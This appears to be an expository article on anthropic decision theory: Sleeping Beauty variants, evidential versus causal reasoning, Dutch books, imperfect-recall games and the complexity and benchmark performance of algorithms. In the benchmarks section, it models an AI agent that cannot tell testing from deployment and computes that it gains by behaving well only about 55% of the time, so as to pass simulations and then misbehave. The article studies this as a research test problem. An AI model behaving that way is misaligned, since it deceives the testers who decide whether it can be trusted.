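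DiGiovanni had discussed this kind of behaviour, known as managing the anthropic news, in a footnote to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He agrees that it is counterintuitive but compares it to older counterexamples to EDT, such as XOR blackmail. In that problem, a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has struck or the recipient will pay, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying proves that no disaster has occurred, so EDT recommends paying. DiGiovanni accepts this and points out that she could have committed beforehand to refuse. The agent with the lottery ticket has no equally safe time to commit.

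Finnveden adds that a similar scheme works against evidential theorists who use SSA. He credits Vivek Hebbar with the idea of combining "buy and copy" with an existing Dutch book. For some wide reference classes, the original policy is enough. If the class includes everyone in the agent's present state and 11 outsiders who exist whether or not she wins, she values the policy at $10.71. This value approaches $91 as the number of outsiders grows.

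### Which theory is at fault

The lottery example led to a dispute in 2026 on Finnveden's Shortform, a page of brief posts. One participant agreed that "buy and copy" is a bad policy but blamed EDT alone, because EDT always recommends the act that would be the best news. On this view, the agent could keep updating but should switch to something like functional decision theory, under which she chooses as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure. Another participant knew of no case in which EDT recommends managing the news except because of anthropic updating, and so blamed the combination of EDT and anthropic updating.

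The combination better explains the mistake in this example, because changing either part is enough to avoid it. An evidential halfer donates the $10, as shown above, and so does a causal thirder. Even if the causal thirder expects to follow "buy and copy", she has a credence of 1/11 that she is the original agent and the draw is still to come, in which case buying costs the charity $9 on average. If she is one of the copies, the draw is over and her choice makes no difference.

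A thirder who used functional decision theory would still be vulnerable to Briggs's bets. Like EDT, the theory treats Beauty's two awakenings as choosing together, so she would still double count. Finnveden also doubts that functional decision theory clearly does better than EDT on the general problem of updating.

A third participant defended the updating agent in Christiano's calculator example, who will risk about $9,800 to win $1. The participant argued that when she sees "true", she learns both that X is probably true and that she probably has many copies who will bet with her. The participant compared her to an agent who consults the same calculator and is then cloned by a separate device, which works 99% of the time if the display was right and 1% of the time if it was wrong. That agent should accept odds of about 9,800 to 1.

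A reply in the thread points out that the two cases differ because accepting those odds is also the best policy in advance for the agent with the cloning device. Two separate chance events favour her, so the odds are 0.99 × 0.99 to 0.01 × 0.01. In Christiano's example, the calculators' errors are the only chance events, and the best policy in advance is to accept odds of only 99 to 1.

### Reasons before verdicts

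DiGiovanni has not changed his position. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, March 2026) extends his argument about belief to decision theory in general. He argues that a choice needs reasons, and that a strong feeling that an option is right is only a claim that such reasons exist. In his example, a friend feels sure that he should play a casino dice game and concludes from this that he will probably win, when he should have started with the odds.

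Similarly, DiGiovanni thinks an agent's beliefs and values should justify her preferences, and her preferences should justify her choices. Someone who adopts a credence because it leads to a good pattern of bets reverses this order. He says this arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, though he adds that there is much more to say. He repeats his advice that an agent who wants to avoid a Dutch book should make a commitment rather than change her beliefs.

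By this standard, a critic needs a reason to reject "buy and copy" beyond its being obviously wrong. One such reason is that making copies after the draw doesn't help the charity. DiGiovanni discusses a general form of this objection, that decisions should not be about managing the news, and says he might still accept news management if the independent case for EDT is strong enough. *How to not do decision theory backwards* also lists the apparent irrationality of dynamic inconsistency as a possible reason. Someone convinced by the dynamic inconsistency reason can accept DiGiovanni's method and still think that Briggs's bets count against the evidential thirder.

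Another participant in the 2026 discussion at first tentatively held that evidential theorists should never update, but later came to doubt that updating leads them to bet badly in the examples. In a very large universe, an agent's choice is also evidence about how similar people bet on questions she knows nothing about. She wants those people to follow policies that do well on average, which gives her a reason to follow such a policy herself.

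Suppose K Beauties take part in separate experiments, each with her own coin, and each cares about everyone's winnings and expects all the others to choose as she does. If they all accept Briggs's waking bet, their expected total on Sunday is −5K, leaving out *e*. An evidential thirder who wakes values accepting at 5 − 5K. That is zero for a single Beauty, so a small *e* is enough to make her accept, but it is already −5 for two. If K agents can each buy a lottery ticket and copy themselves after a win, an evidential thirder values the policy at K + 90 dollars. Donating would raise 10K dollars, so she prefers to donate if there are more than ten agents. Having more agents could help in both examples because her error stays the same size while the true cost of the policy grows.

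Finnveden thinks this argument may be right but finds it unsatisfying. The argument depends on the universe being large and on most decisions being small in comparison. If a single decision were important enough and common enough across the universe, an evidential theorist who updates would have reason to treat it as an exception and double count.

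## When copies are alike but not identical

An evidential halfer bets well as long as her choice is evidence about exactly those copies who share her information. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make every awakening look the same. But she can lose money if two copies see different things and still decide alike, or if two copies with the same evidence decide differently.

### Coloured paper

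The red and blue papers of Technicolor Beauty come from Titelbaum's *Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008). In the original version, one of the experimenters, a friend of Beauty's, rolls a die to decide which colour she sees each day.

The papers give Beauty a name for the present day that she could already use on Sunday. When she wakes and sees red, she learns that she is awake on the red-paper day. This was certain to happen under tails but had only an even chance under heads, so by Bayes's theorem her credence in heads should be

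(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Halfing gives the same figure. Titelbaum argues that 1/3 must then be right without the papers too. When Beauty has woken but hasn't yet looked at the paper, she knows that she will see either red or blue, and that her credence in heads will be 1/3 in both cases. It should therefore be 1/3 already, although her evidence about the coin is no better than in the original problem.

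A halfer has to reject this last step, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* objects that the Technicolor argument treats overlapping events as disjoint. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both the red-paper day and the blue-paper day. Because these events overlap, heads can have a probability of 1/3 given either one and still have a probability of 1/2 overall. But "today's paper is red" and "today's paper is blue" can't both be true, so a halfer must also deny that Beauty may update in the ordinary way on claims about today. Trivial details such as Briggs's coin tosses then affect her credence, and Titelbaum points out that a fly in the room or an experimenter's cough would be enough.

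The philosopher John Pittard thinks a halfer should keep a credence of 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty. Conitzer describes a rule that would allow this, in which Beauty treats her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings in the actual world. The rule is SSA with all her awakenings in the reference class.

On Pittard's reading, two people can disagree even if they share all their information. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether a friend visits on Monday or Tuesday, and the friend finds Beauty awake. The friend can rule out only a Tuesday visit under heads, and so gives heads 1/3. Beauty stays at 1/2 on Pittard's reading, because her awakening had an even chance of including the visit under both heads and tails. A bookmaker could sell the friend a ticket on tails for 65 cents and Beauty a ticket on heads for 49 cents, each paying $1, and keep 14 cents either way. Pittard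 accepts such disagreements as reasonable. So does a forum post, *Sleeping Beauty*, which distinguishes first-person reasoning from that of an impartial observer. With the minimal reference class, Beauty gives heads 1/3, as her friend does.

For an evidential theorist, the better reading depends on what her choice is evidence for. Suppose Beauty expects to choose the same way whether she sees red or blue. In Technicolor Beauty, the minimal class gives tails a credence of 2/3, and she counts two bets under tails, as an evidential thirder does. Briggs's Dutch book against the evidential thirder therefore works against her too. Pittard's reading would protect her from it here, because it gives tails a credence of only 1/2.

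### Three rooms

Conitzer constructed a case in which all these belief rules agree, so that no one can blame the loss on Beauty's credences. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual amnesia. A fair coin with a white side and a black side determines the colour of Monday's room. A second fair coin has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands on grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is black or white, whichever Monday's room was not.

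A bookmaker offers two kinds of bet. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if the coin landed on "opposite". The bookmaker offers nothing in a grey room.

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
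| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday ticket | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday ticket | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday ticket | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| **Total** | **−2** | **−2** | **−2** | **−2** |

The Sunday ticket is worth 1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = 1, so she buys it whichever decision theory she follows.

Suppose she then wakes in a white room. She can rule out only the last world in the table. Each of the other three contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders both give each of them a credence of 1/3. If she follows CDT, she values the waking ticket at

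2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2,

and declines it. If she follows EDT, she notes that nothing in the problem favours white over black. Buying now is strong evidence that she also buys in black rooms, so she expects to gain 18 if the coin landed on "opposite". She values the ticket at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4,

and buys it. By the same reasoning she buys in a black room as well, and she loses 2 in all four worlds. The bookmaker needs to know only what she knows, which is the colour of the room.

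On Sunday, a plan to buy every waking ticket is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, with white and black rooms each contributing −1.5. When she wakes in a white room, the ticket in front of her is worth −2, but she now values her black-room tickets at 2/3 × 9 = +6. Black rooms occur in three of the four worlds, and a black-room ticket loses only in the world with black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. Seeing white rules out that world, and she still counts the black-room decision as hers, so the purchase looks profitable.

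Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe doesn't cover this case. If Beauty's information can vary, her total in each world is what she wins with her present information plus what she wins with other information. The second amount cancels when she compares buying with declining, but only if her present choice is no evidence about that amount. Conitzer describes how a causal thirder would see this: the evidential theorist mistakenly counts a bet once for every awakening *like* the present one, and the halfer mistakenly gives no extra credence to worlds with more awakenings *indistinguishable* from it. In the standard problem these are the same awakenings, so the two mistakes cancel. Awakenings in white and black rooms are alike but distinguishable, so the second mistake no longer cancels the first.

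The problem also arises without a bookmaker. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer gives a simpler example with a three-sided coin that is equally likely to land on heads, tails or its edge. Beauty wakes once in room 1 on heads, once in room 2 on tails, and once in each room on edge. At each awakening, pressing Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 on edge. Before the toss, always pressing Left has an expected value of 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always pressing Right has an expected value of 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33. When she wakes in room 1, she gives heads and edge 1/2 each. A causal theorist then values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1. An evidential theorist who expects to press the same button in room 2 values Left at 1.5 and Right at 2, so she presses Right, even though that plan has the lower expected value before the toss.

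### Two Beauties with one account

Conitzer also gives a version of the three-room case without amnesia. Two Beauties, White and Black, are psychological twins who can't communicate. White wakes in every case where the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black wakes in every case where the original would have woken in a black one. They wake at the same time in separate rooms, and both want to maximise the balance of a joint account. The bookmaker splits the Sunday ticket in half and sells one half to each.

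| | Only White wakes | Both wake | Only Black wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sunday tickets, combined | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White's waking ticket | −24 | +9 | none |
| Black's waking ticket | none | +9 | −24 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **−2** | **−2** |

When White wakes, her credence that Black is awake too is 2/3. If she is an evidential theorist, she assumes that Black will do as she does, so she values buying at +4 and buys. Black does the same.

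A single bookmaker dealing with both women would know more than either of them, but this advantage disappears if two bookmakers share an account and each accompanies one woman. Rational players can both end up worse off in a prisoner's dilemma, so a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person. Conitzer replies that the prisoners' preferences conflict, whereas White and Black want exactly the same thing.

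### Ways out of the loss

The evidential theorist could insist that her choice in a white room is no evidence about choices made in black rooms. Tewolde and colleagues build this into their definition of a stable policy for EDT with halfing, in which an agent reconsiders one information set at a time. On this assumption, Beauty values the waking ticket at −2 and declines it.

The assumption that Beauty's choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black room is convenient for defining stability, but it may not match the evidence she has. Conitzer compares it to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and concluding nothing about how she treats people on her right. If a brain scan showed Beauty that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white and black rooms, the assumption would be reasonable. But a scan could just as well show that colour has no influence on her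 decisions. A Dutch book that works in only some such cases still reveals a problem with EDT.

Weakening the correlation does little to prevent the Dutch book. Let *s* be the amount by which buying in a white room raises the probability that she buys in a black one. The waking ticket is then worth −2 + 6*s*, so she buys it if *s* is greater than 1/3. If she is 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms, *s* is 0.98 and the ticket is worth 3.88. Conitzer likewise finds that the Dutch book still works at 99% confidence.

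She might instead restrict EDT to correlations with things in her environment, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's decision, and ignore what her choice reveals about other choices like it. Conitzer doubts that anyone can make this distinction coherently. The restriction would also undo the evidential halfer's answer to Hitchcock's Dutch book, which depends on treating her choice as evidence about her other awakening. Someone who restricted EDT this way would need a thirder's credences to bet well.

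An agent who doesn't update still includes in her calculation the world where the room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. She therefore assigns a value of −3 to a policy of buying and refuses to buy, but this requires her to ignore the colour of the room as evidence.

The last option is to change the reference class again. If it includes the white and black awakenings but not the grey ones, Beauty's credence in "opposite" on seeing white is 1/2 instead of 2/3. The waking ticket is then worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, as it was on Sunday. Conitzer objects that the only apparent reason to exclude the grey awakenings is that the bookmaker offers no bets in them, and that a credence about a coin shouldn't depend on where bets are offered.

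### Where the evidential thirder does better

If an agent's choice is evidence about copies with different information, EDT can even work better with thirding than with halfing. Conitzer (2015) gives an example in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* and uses it to argue against halfing as a theory of belief. Experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on Monday and sees the first coin, then wakes on Tuesday and sees the second, but she can't tell the coins apart. How confident should she be that they landed the same way?

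If she sees heads, a halfer rules out only the world with two tails. The coins match in one of the remaining three, so her credence in a match is 1/3, as it is if she sees tails. She therefore knows on Sunday, when her credence is 1/2, that it will fall to 1/3 whatever she sees. If the experimenters then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2. A thirder who sees heads gives double weight to the world with two heads, because she sees heads on both awakenings there, so her credence in a match stays at 1/2.

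Pittard's reading of halfing also gives 1/2 here. But if the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads, she sees heads at every awakening in each remaining world, and her credence in a match drops to 1/3. So to form a belief on seeing heads, she has to know whether she would have been woken if the coin had landed tails.

Suppose that at every awakening, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins 2 if the coins differ and loses 3 if they match. On Sunday, the expected value of always accepting is 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6 = −1. If she is an evidential theorist who expects to make the same choice whether she sees heads or tails, she will bet twice in every world.

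- With halfing, she values accepting at 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 6 = +0.67, and accepts.
- With thirding, she values it at 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6 = −1, and refuses.

A bet made on Sunday that wins 5 if the coins match and loses 5 if they differ is fair. Adding it completes a Dutch book against the evidential halfer, who loses 1 overall whether or not the coins match.

### Red jackets

So far, Beauty's choice has been tied to more awakenings than those that share her information, but it can also be tied to fewer. An appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes ten people in a room with their eyes closed. God picks one at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails, all ten do. God offers everyone in a red jacket a deal that pays 1 + C dollars on heads and costs $1 on tails. Each person can see only her own jacket, and everyone in red has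 the same evidence.

Before the jackets appear, each person's expected gain from a policy of accepting is

1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 1,

which is negative whenever C is below 9.

Somebody gets a red jacket however the coin lands, so a halfer who finds herself wearing one still assigns heads a probability of 1/2. If she is an evidential theorist, cares equally about all ten people, and is certain that they choose as she does, she weighs a gain of 1 + C against a loss of 10, so she accepts only if C is above 9, as she should. But people with the same evidence might differ in unconscious ways that affect their decisions. If her accepting raises the probability that each of the others accepts by only 0.8, she counts a loss of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and accepts whenever C is above 7.2. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts whenever C is above zero. At C = 5, for example, this policy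 loses each person 20 cents on average.

A causal thirder gives heads a credence of 1/11 and accepts only when C is above 9, whether or not she cares about the others. A selfish evidential thirder does the same. DiGiovanni calls the evidential halfer's mistake a failure to "single-count", because neither her credence nor her stakes give full weight to the other nine people. Refusing to make even the halfer's modest update doesn't fix this. DiGiovanni concludes that judging beliefs by whether they lead to good policies doesn't always favour halfing, even for someone who accepts EDT.

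The example requires the ten people to have exactly the same evidence, but ordinary people know their own names. If Ann sees that she is wearing a red jacket, she can rule out the nine heads worlds in which someone else gets it, so she gives heads 1/11 even if she is a halfer. The case therefore needs near-perfect duplicates. It is uncertain whether perfect duplicates could often decide differently. DiGiovanni finds this plausible but knows of no peer-reviewed argument for it. Selfish duplicates are much easier to imagine, so the example is more convincing as a point about values.

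### What each pairing requires

One condition covers all these cases, provided that payoffs are additive and everyone who faces the bet in a given world faces the same bet. As before, *n*(W) is the number of awakenings or people in W with the agent's present information. Let *m*(W) be the number of gains she counts in W when she decides whether to accept a bet. Her own bet adds 1, and each other bettor adds the amount by which her accepting raises the probability that that bettor accepts, multiplied by the weight she gives that bettor's winnings relative to her own.

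Briggs's acceptance condition weights a gain in W by P(W) × *n*(W). An agent weights the same gain by her credence in W multiplied by *m*(W). Her bets agree with her plan for every possible set of payoffs only if the two weights are proportional across all the worlds consistent with her evidence.

| Case | *n* in the open worlds | *m* for an evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty: heads, tails | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
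| Three rooms, seeing white: grey, opposite | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Two coins, seeing heads: differ, match | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Red jackets, partly correlated: heads, tails | 1, 10 | 1, 8.2 |
| Red jackets, selfish: heads, tails | 1, 10 | 1, 1 |

An evidential halfer weights a gain by P(W) × *m*(W), so she needs *m* to be proportional to *n*. The natural way to meet this condition is for her choice to be conclusive evidence of what everyone with her information does and no evidence about anyone else, and for her to value the winnings of all who share her information as much as her own. Only the first case in the table qualifies.

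An evidential thirder gives each world W the weight P(W) × *n*(W) × *m*(W), so to bet well she needs *m* to be the same in every open world. She bets well in the two-coin case and in the selfish version of the red jackets. More generally, she bets well if she cares only about her own winnings, or if her choice is no evidence about what anyone else chooses.

A causal theorist counts only her own bet, which fixes *m* at 1. If she is a halfer, she still needs *n* to be the same in every open world, as it is in the three-room case. If she is a thirder, her weight is already P(W) × *n*(W), so she doesn't need to know which copies decide as she does or care what they win. She only needs the payoffs to be additive. If they aren't, how much she cares about her copies' winnings can matter again.

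## When a stable policy is not the best policy

An agent who combines CDT with thirding, or EDT with halfing, never sees a gain in leaving the ex ante optimal policy if she expects to follow it. But she may also see no gain in leaving a much worse policy if she expects to follow that one. The two combinations differ in which bad policies are stable in this way.

### From optimal to stable

Every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT with halfing, and every policy that is stable under EDT with halfing is also stable under CDT with thirding. This is because an evidential halfer compares her policy only with those that differ from it at one information set, while a causal thirder, by the slope lemma, notices only small changes that bring a gain in proportion to their size. Oesterheld and Conitzer established this hierarchy, and Tewolde and colleagues show with small examples that neither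 converse holds. A single agent who can randomise always has an optimal policy, so she has at least one stable policy of each kind.

### The driver who always exits

Wei Dai proposed a variant of the absent-minded driver in which the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should clearly always continue. But a causal thirder who expects to leave at every exit is certain that he is at the first one, because he would never have got past it. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. He therefore leaves, by reasoning that Dai found obviously crazy.

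If he expects to continue with probability *p*, his credence that he is at the first exit is again 1/(1 + *p*). Leaving is worth 1/(1 + *p*) and continuing is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*). Continuing therefore looks better only if *p* is above 1/4, which gives him three stable policies.

| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff in advance | Value of leaving at an exit | Value of continuing at an exit |
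|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Judged in advance, a policy is worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 1/4. That stable policy is therefore the worst he could adopt, although any slight change in what he expects of himself would push him away from it.

An evidential halfer values each policy at 1 − *p* + 2*p*² at the exit too, and chooses *p* = 1.

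The causal thirder gains nothing by continuing at one exit unless he also continues at the other. Raising the prize for passing both exits to a million would not help him if he were certain that he would leave at the next one. If he had any real doubt, it would help, because continuing would look better once *p* exceeded one in two million. Adding exits makes the problem worse. If the prize stays at 2 but he has to pass ten exits to win it, and every exit after the first is worth 0, continuing looks better only if *p* exceeds 0.72. With a hundred exits, *p* must exceed 0.95.

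### A change that takes two rooms

An evidential halfer still takes her choices at other information sets as given. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, she therefore gets a fifth less than the best available expected payoff. The agent starts in a red room with three buttons: left, centre and right. If she presses left, she returns to the red room with no memory of having been there. Centre and right both lead to a blue room with two buttons, X and Y. She wins 5 if she presses left, then right, then X, and 1 if she presses right straight away and then Y. She wins nothing otherwise.

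If she presses left with probability *l* and right with probability *r* in red rooms, and X with probability *x* in blue rooms, her expected payoff is

5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*).

The best policy is to toss a coin between left and right and always press X, which is worth 5/4. But suppose she expects always to press right and then Y, which is worth 1. In the red room, she reasons that pressing left could help only if she later pressed X, but she expects to press Y. In the blue room, she reasons that pressing X could help only if she had pressed left earlier, but she expects that she pressed right instead. She would start pressing left some of the time only if *x* were above 1/6, and she would switch to X only if *l* were above 1/5, so neither change is worth making alone.

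| Red room | Blue room | Expected payoff | Stable for a causal thirder? | Stable for an evidential halfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always centre | Always X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Left 1/5, right 4/5 | X 1/4, Y 3/4 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Always right | Always Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left 1/2, right 1/2 | Always X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A stable policy can be worse than the best one by any amount. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes an agent who chooses left or right twice, at two different information sets, and forgets her first choice before making the second. Going right both times yields 2, going left both times yields 1, and going once each way yields 0. If she expects to go left, she goes left at each point, and she would do the same if going right twice yielded a billion. No information set comes up twice here, so CDT and EDT give the same answer.

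Coordination problems of this kind can produce sure losses. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake twice, and each time someone offers her a contract. Signing both times costs her 1, signing only once costs her 2, and never signing costs nothing. If she is a causal thirder who expects to sign, she signs, because refusing now would raise the cost from 1 to 2. If the awakenings look alike, an evidential halfer compares signing twice with never signing, and refuses. But if the rooms are different colors, and she treats her choice in one as no evidence about her choice in the other, she can lose 1 in the same way. Neither Conitzer's theorem about additive games nor Briggs's proof covers this contract, because the cost of signing at one awakening depends on whether she signs at the other.

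### What randomising contributes

In the red room, the evidential halfer can move away from "always centre, then X" only because she can randomise. If she could only switch from one button to another, she would gain nothing, because always pressing left and always pressing right are both worth nothing when she presses X afterwards. A mixture of left and right works because she might press left the first time and right the second. The causal thirder misses this improvement even if she can randomise. Shifting a small probability *ε* from centre to the other two buttons in equal parts raises her payoff by 5*ε*²/4, but this gain disappears when she considers one press at a time.

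If an agent can't randomise, a policy that is stable for an evidential halfer may not be stable for a causal thirder. In the original driver problem, an evidential halfer who compares only deterministic plans will stick with always continuing, but a causal thirder limited to those plans has no stable policy. That part of the hierarchy depends on the agent being able to shift probabilities slightly.

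Randomising can raise the best achievable expected payoff only if one course of events can pass through the same information set more than once. Otherwise the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set, so some deterministic plan is optimal.

With an opponent, CDT has an advantage. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has at least one combination of policies that is stable in the causal sense, provided that the players can randomise. The same is not true of EDT. In their example, an absent-minded driver is fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits. A camera at the second exit means that leaving there always fails. If the driver continues with probability *p* and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability *q*, she escapes with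 probability

*p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

For any *q* between 0 and 1, either always leaving or always continuing is better for her than any mixture, but the policeman can defeat either one if he expects it. An evidential halfer therefore never settles on a policy.

A causal thirder may settle on a bad policy. In one stable combination, she always leaves at the first exit, where the policeman is waiting, so she is sure to fail. Always continuing would be sure to succeed, but the combination is stable because continuing only once would take her to the camera. In the other, *p* is about 0.62 and *q* about 0.45, and she escapes 38% of the time, although always leaving would raise this to 55%. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach suits only agents who control nothing beyond their immediate act, and that it can fail to rule out equilibria that seem unrealistic.

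### How hard the policies are to find

An agent who can work out the best plan in advance needn't worry about inferior stable policies, but working it out can take too long.

In one of their proofs, Tewolde and colleagues turn a standard logic puzzle into a decision problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each about three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. In the decision problem, chance picks a clause, and the agent visits three rooms, one for each of its variables. In each room she answers "true" or "false" without knowing which clause chance picked or what she has already answered. She wins 1 if her answers satisfy the clause. She can be sure of winning only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding her best plan is at least as hard as solving the puzzle, which is NP-hard. A deterministic plan is stable, under either pairing, if changing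 any one variable never increases the number of satisfied clauses.

Computer scientists use two classes of problems to describe how hard it is to find stable policies. CLS, or continuous local search, contains problems that must have a solution because a process of small, continuous improvements has to end somewhere. PLS, or polynomial local search, covers improvements made in separate steps, and it includes everything in CLS. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Researchers believe that complete problems for either class have no fast general algorithm.

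| Task for a single agent | To many digits of accuracy | To modest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ex ante optimal policy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a stable policy for an evidential halfer | PLS-complete if the number of acts at each information set is limited | Fast if the number of acts is limited |
| Find a stable policy for a causal thirder | CLS-complete | Fast |

Without a limit on the number of acts, the evidential halfer's task has no fast algorithm even for modest accuracy, unless a widely held assumption about NP-hard problems is false. The CLS result at high accuracy applies to games with a known lower limit on how often the agent reaches any information set she reaches at all. *Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids this condition by measuring each gain from the start of the game, so a mistake at a point the agent rarely reaches counts for little.

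Finding a stable policy is easier than finding out how good stable policies can be. Deciding whether an evidential halfer has a stable policy worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether all her stable policies are worth that much. The first problem is also NP-hard for a causal thirder.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* asks whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results give some support for this, but the causal thirder's task is easier partly because she accepts more policies. One of these, in Dai's example, is always leaving the highway, and an agent who settles for it to save time loses half the payoff she could have had.

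### Algorithms and benchmarks

Measuring how far stable policies fall short in practice requires experiments. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the first collection of test problems for forgetful agents and ran several algorithms on 61 of them. The largest had about 23 million points in its decision tree.

Some of the problems involve a tester who simulates an AI agent before deploying it, where the agent can't tell simulation from deployment. In a small example, behaving well in deployment is worth 1 to the agent and misbehaving is worth 10. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, runs a second with the same probability. If the agent misbehaves in a simulation, it gets 0 and the tester never deploys it. An agent that behaves well with probability *g* each time expects

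(1/5 + 4*g*/25 + 16*g*²/25) × (10 − 9*g*),

where the first bracket is its chance of deployment. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but a causal thirder that expects to do so values behaving well just once at 1.8, and carries on misbehaving. This trap is narrow, since the agent would escape if it expected to behave well even 3% of the time.

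Another group of problems resembles the game Battleship. The agent searches a grid or network for hidden groups and remembers its hits but forgets its misses. A medical system might similarly have to delete the records of patients who turned out to be unsuitable donors. The remaining problems are random trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the ex ante optimal policy and proves that the policy it finds is optimal. The other algorithms search only for policies that are stable for a causal thirder. Gradient ascent changes the policy in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts the size of its steps. Regret matching, previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker, keeps a running total for each act of how much better that act would have done than the current policy. It then chooses acts with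 probabilities proportional to their positive totals. A variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero after every round.

In Dai's driver problem, regret matching reaches a stable policy in one step. It moves to always continuing if it starts with *p* above 1/4, and to always leaving if it starts below 1/4. A uniformly random starting point therefore leads to the best policy, always continuing, three times in four.

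| | Gurobi | Gradient ascent | AMSGrad | Regret matching | Regret matching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which it converged | 27.9% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 83.6% | 90.2% |
| Problems on which it matched the best value found | 36.1% | 44.3% | 60.7% | 70.5% | 70.5% |

Regret matching did well even though it has no settings to adjust, while gradient ascent used the best of 4 settings and AMSGrad the best of 27. Regret matching was also often much faster. On a simulation problem with four million points, regret matching+ took 7 minutes and gradient ascent took 45, and both found a policy worth 14.01. Gurobi could not finish any simulation problem with much more than 100,000 points, or any other problem with more than about 20,000.

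*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the variant. It proves that regret matching+, with suitable starting totals, comes within *ε* of a causally stable policy in a number of steps that grows as 1/*ε*⁴. Ordinary regret matching can take exponentially many steps, because an act that did badly early on may build up a large negative total. The algorithm then does not choose that act until its total becomes positive again, even if it is now the only good one.

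On the smaller simulation and Battleship problems, the algorithms that look for stable policies usually matched Gurobi's optimum, but on some of the random problems they found worse policies. Although Gurobi did not finish the three problems below, it found better policies than the other algorithms. The figures for the other algorithms are medians over 12 random starting points.

| Points in the random tree | Gurobi's best policy | Gradient ascent | AMSGrad | Regret matching+ |
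|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 35,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 42,000 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

These shortfalls are modest, but Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which all the algorithms for finding stable policies will very likely get only a tiny fraction of the best payoff. In another of their examples, the payoff is 16*x*²(1 − *x*)², where *x* is the probability of one of two acts. Beauty would face this problem if she woke four times and won 16 for pressing left the first two times and right the last two. Her best policy is to toss a coin at each awakening, which is worth 1. Gradient ascent finds this policy from a nearby starting point. Regret matching overshoots to always left or always right, which are worth nothing, and stays there because changing a single press would still win nothing.

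## Whether betting results show what to believe

In that last game, Beauty can end up with nothing even though nobody would dispute her beliefs. There is no coin, and she is equally likely to be at any of the four awakenings. So a poor payoff doesn't always mean that a credence is faulty. Yet Hitchcock's tickets support thirding, and Briggs's bets support halfing, only if we can infer what an agent should believe from how her bets turn out.

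DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses the name "pragmatism" for a view that permits inferring what to believe from betting results. A pragmatist endorses a rule for self-locating credences if and only if the agent uses the resulting credences to make her choices and those choices meet standards such as avoiding Dutch books, and holds that nothing else could favour one rule over another.

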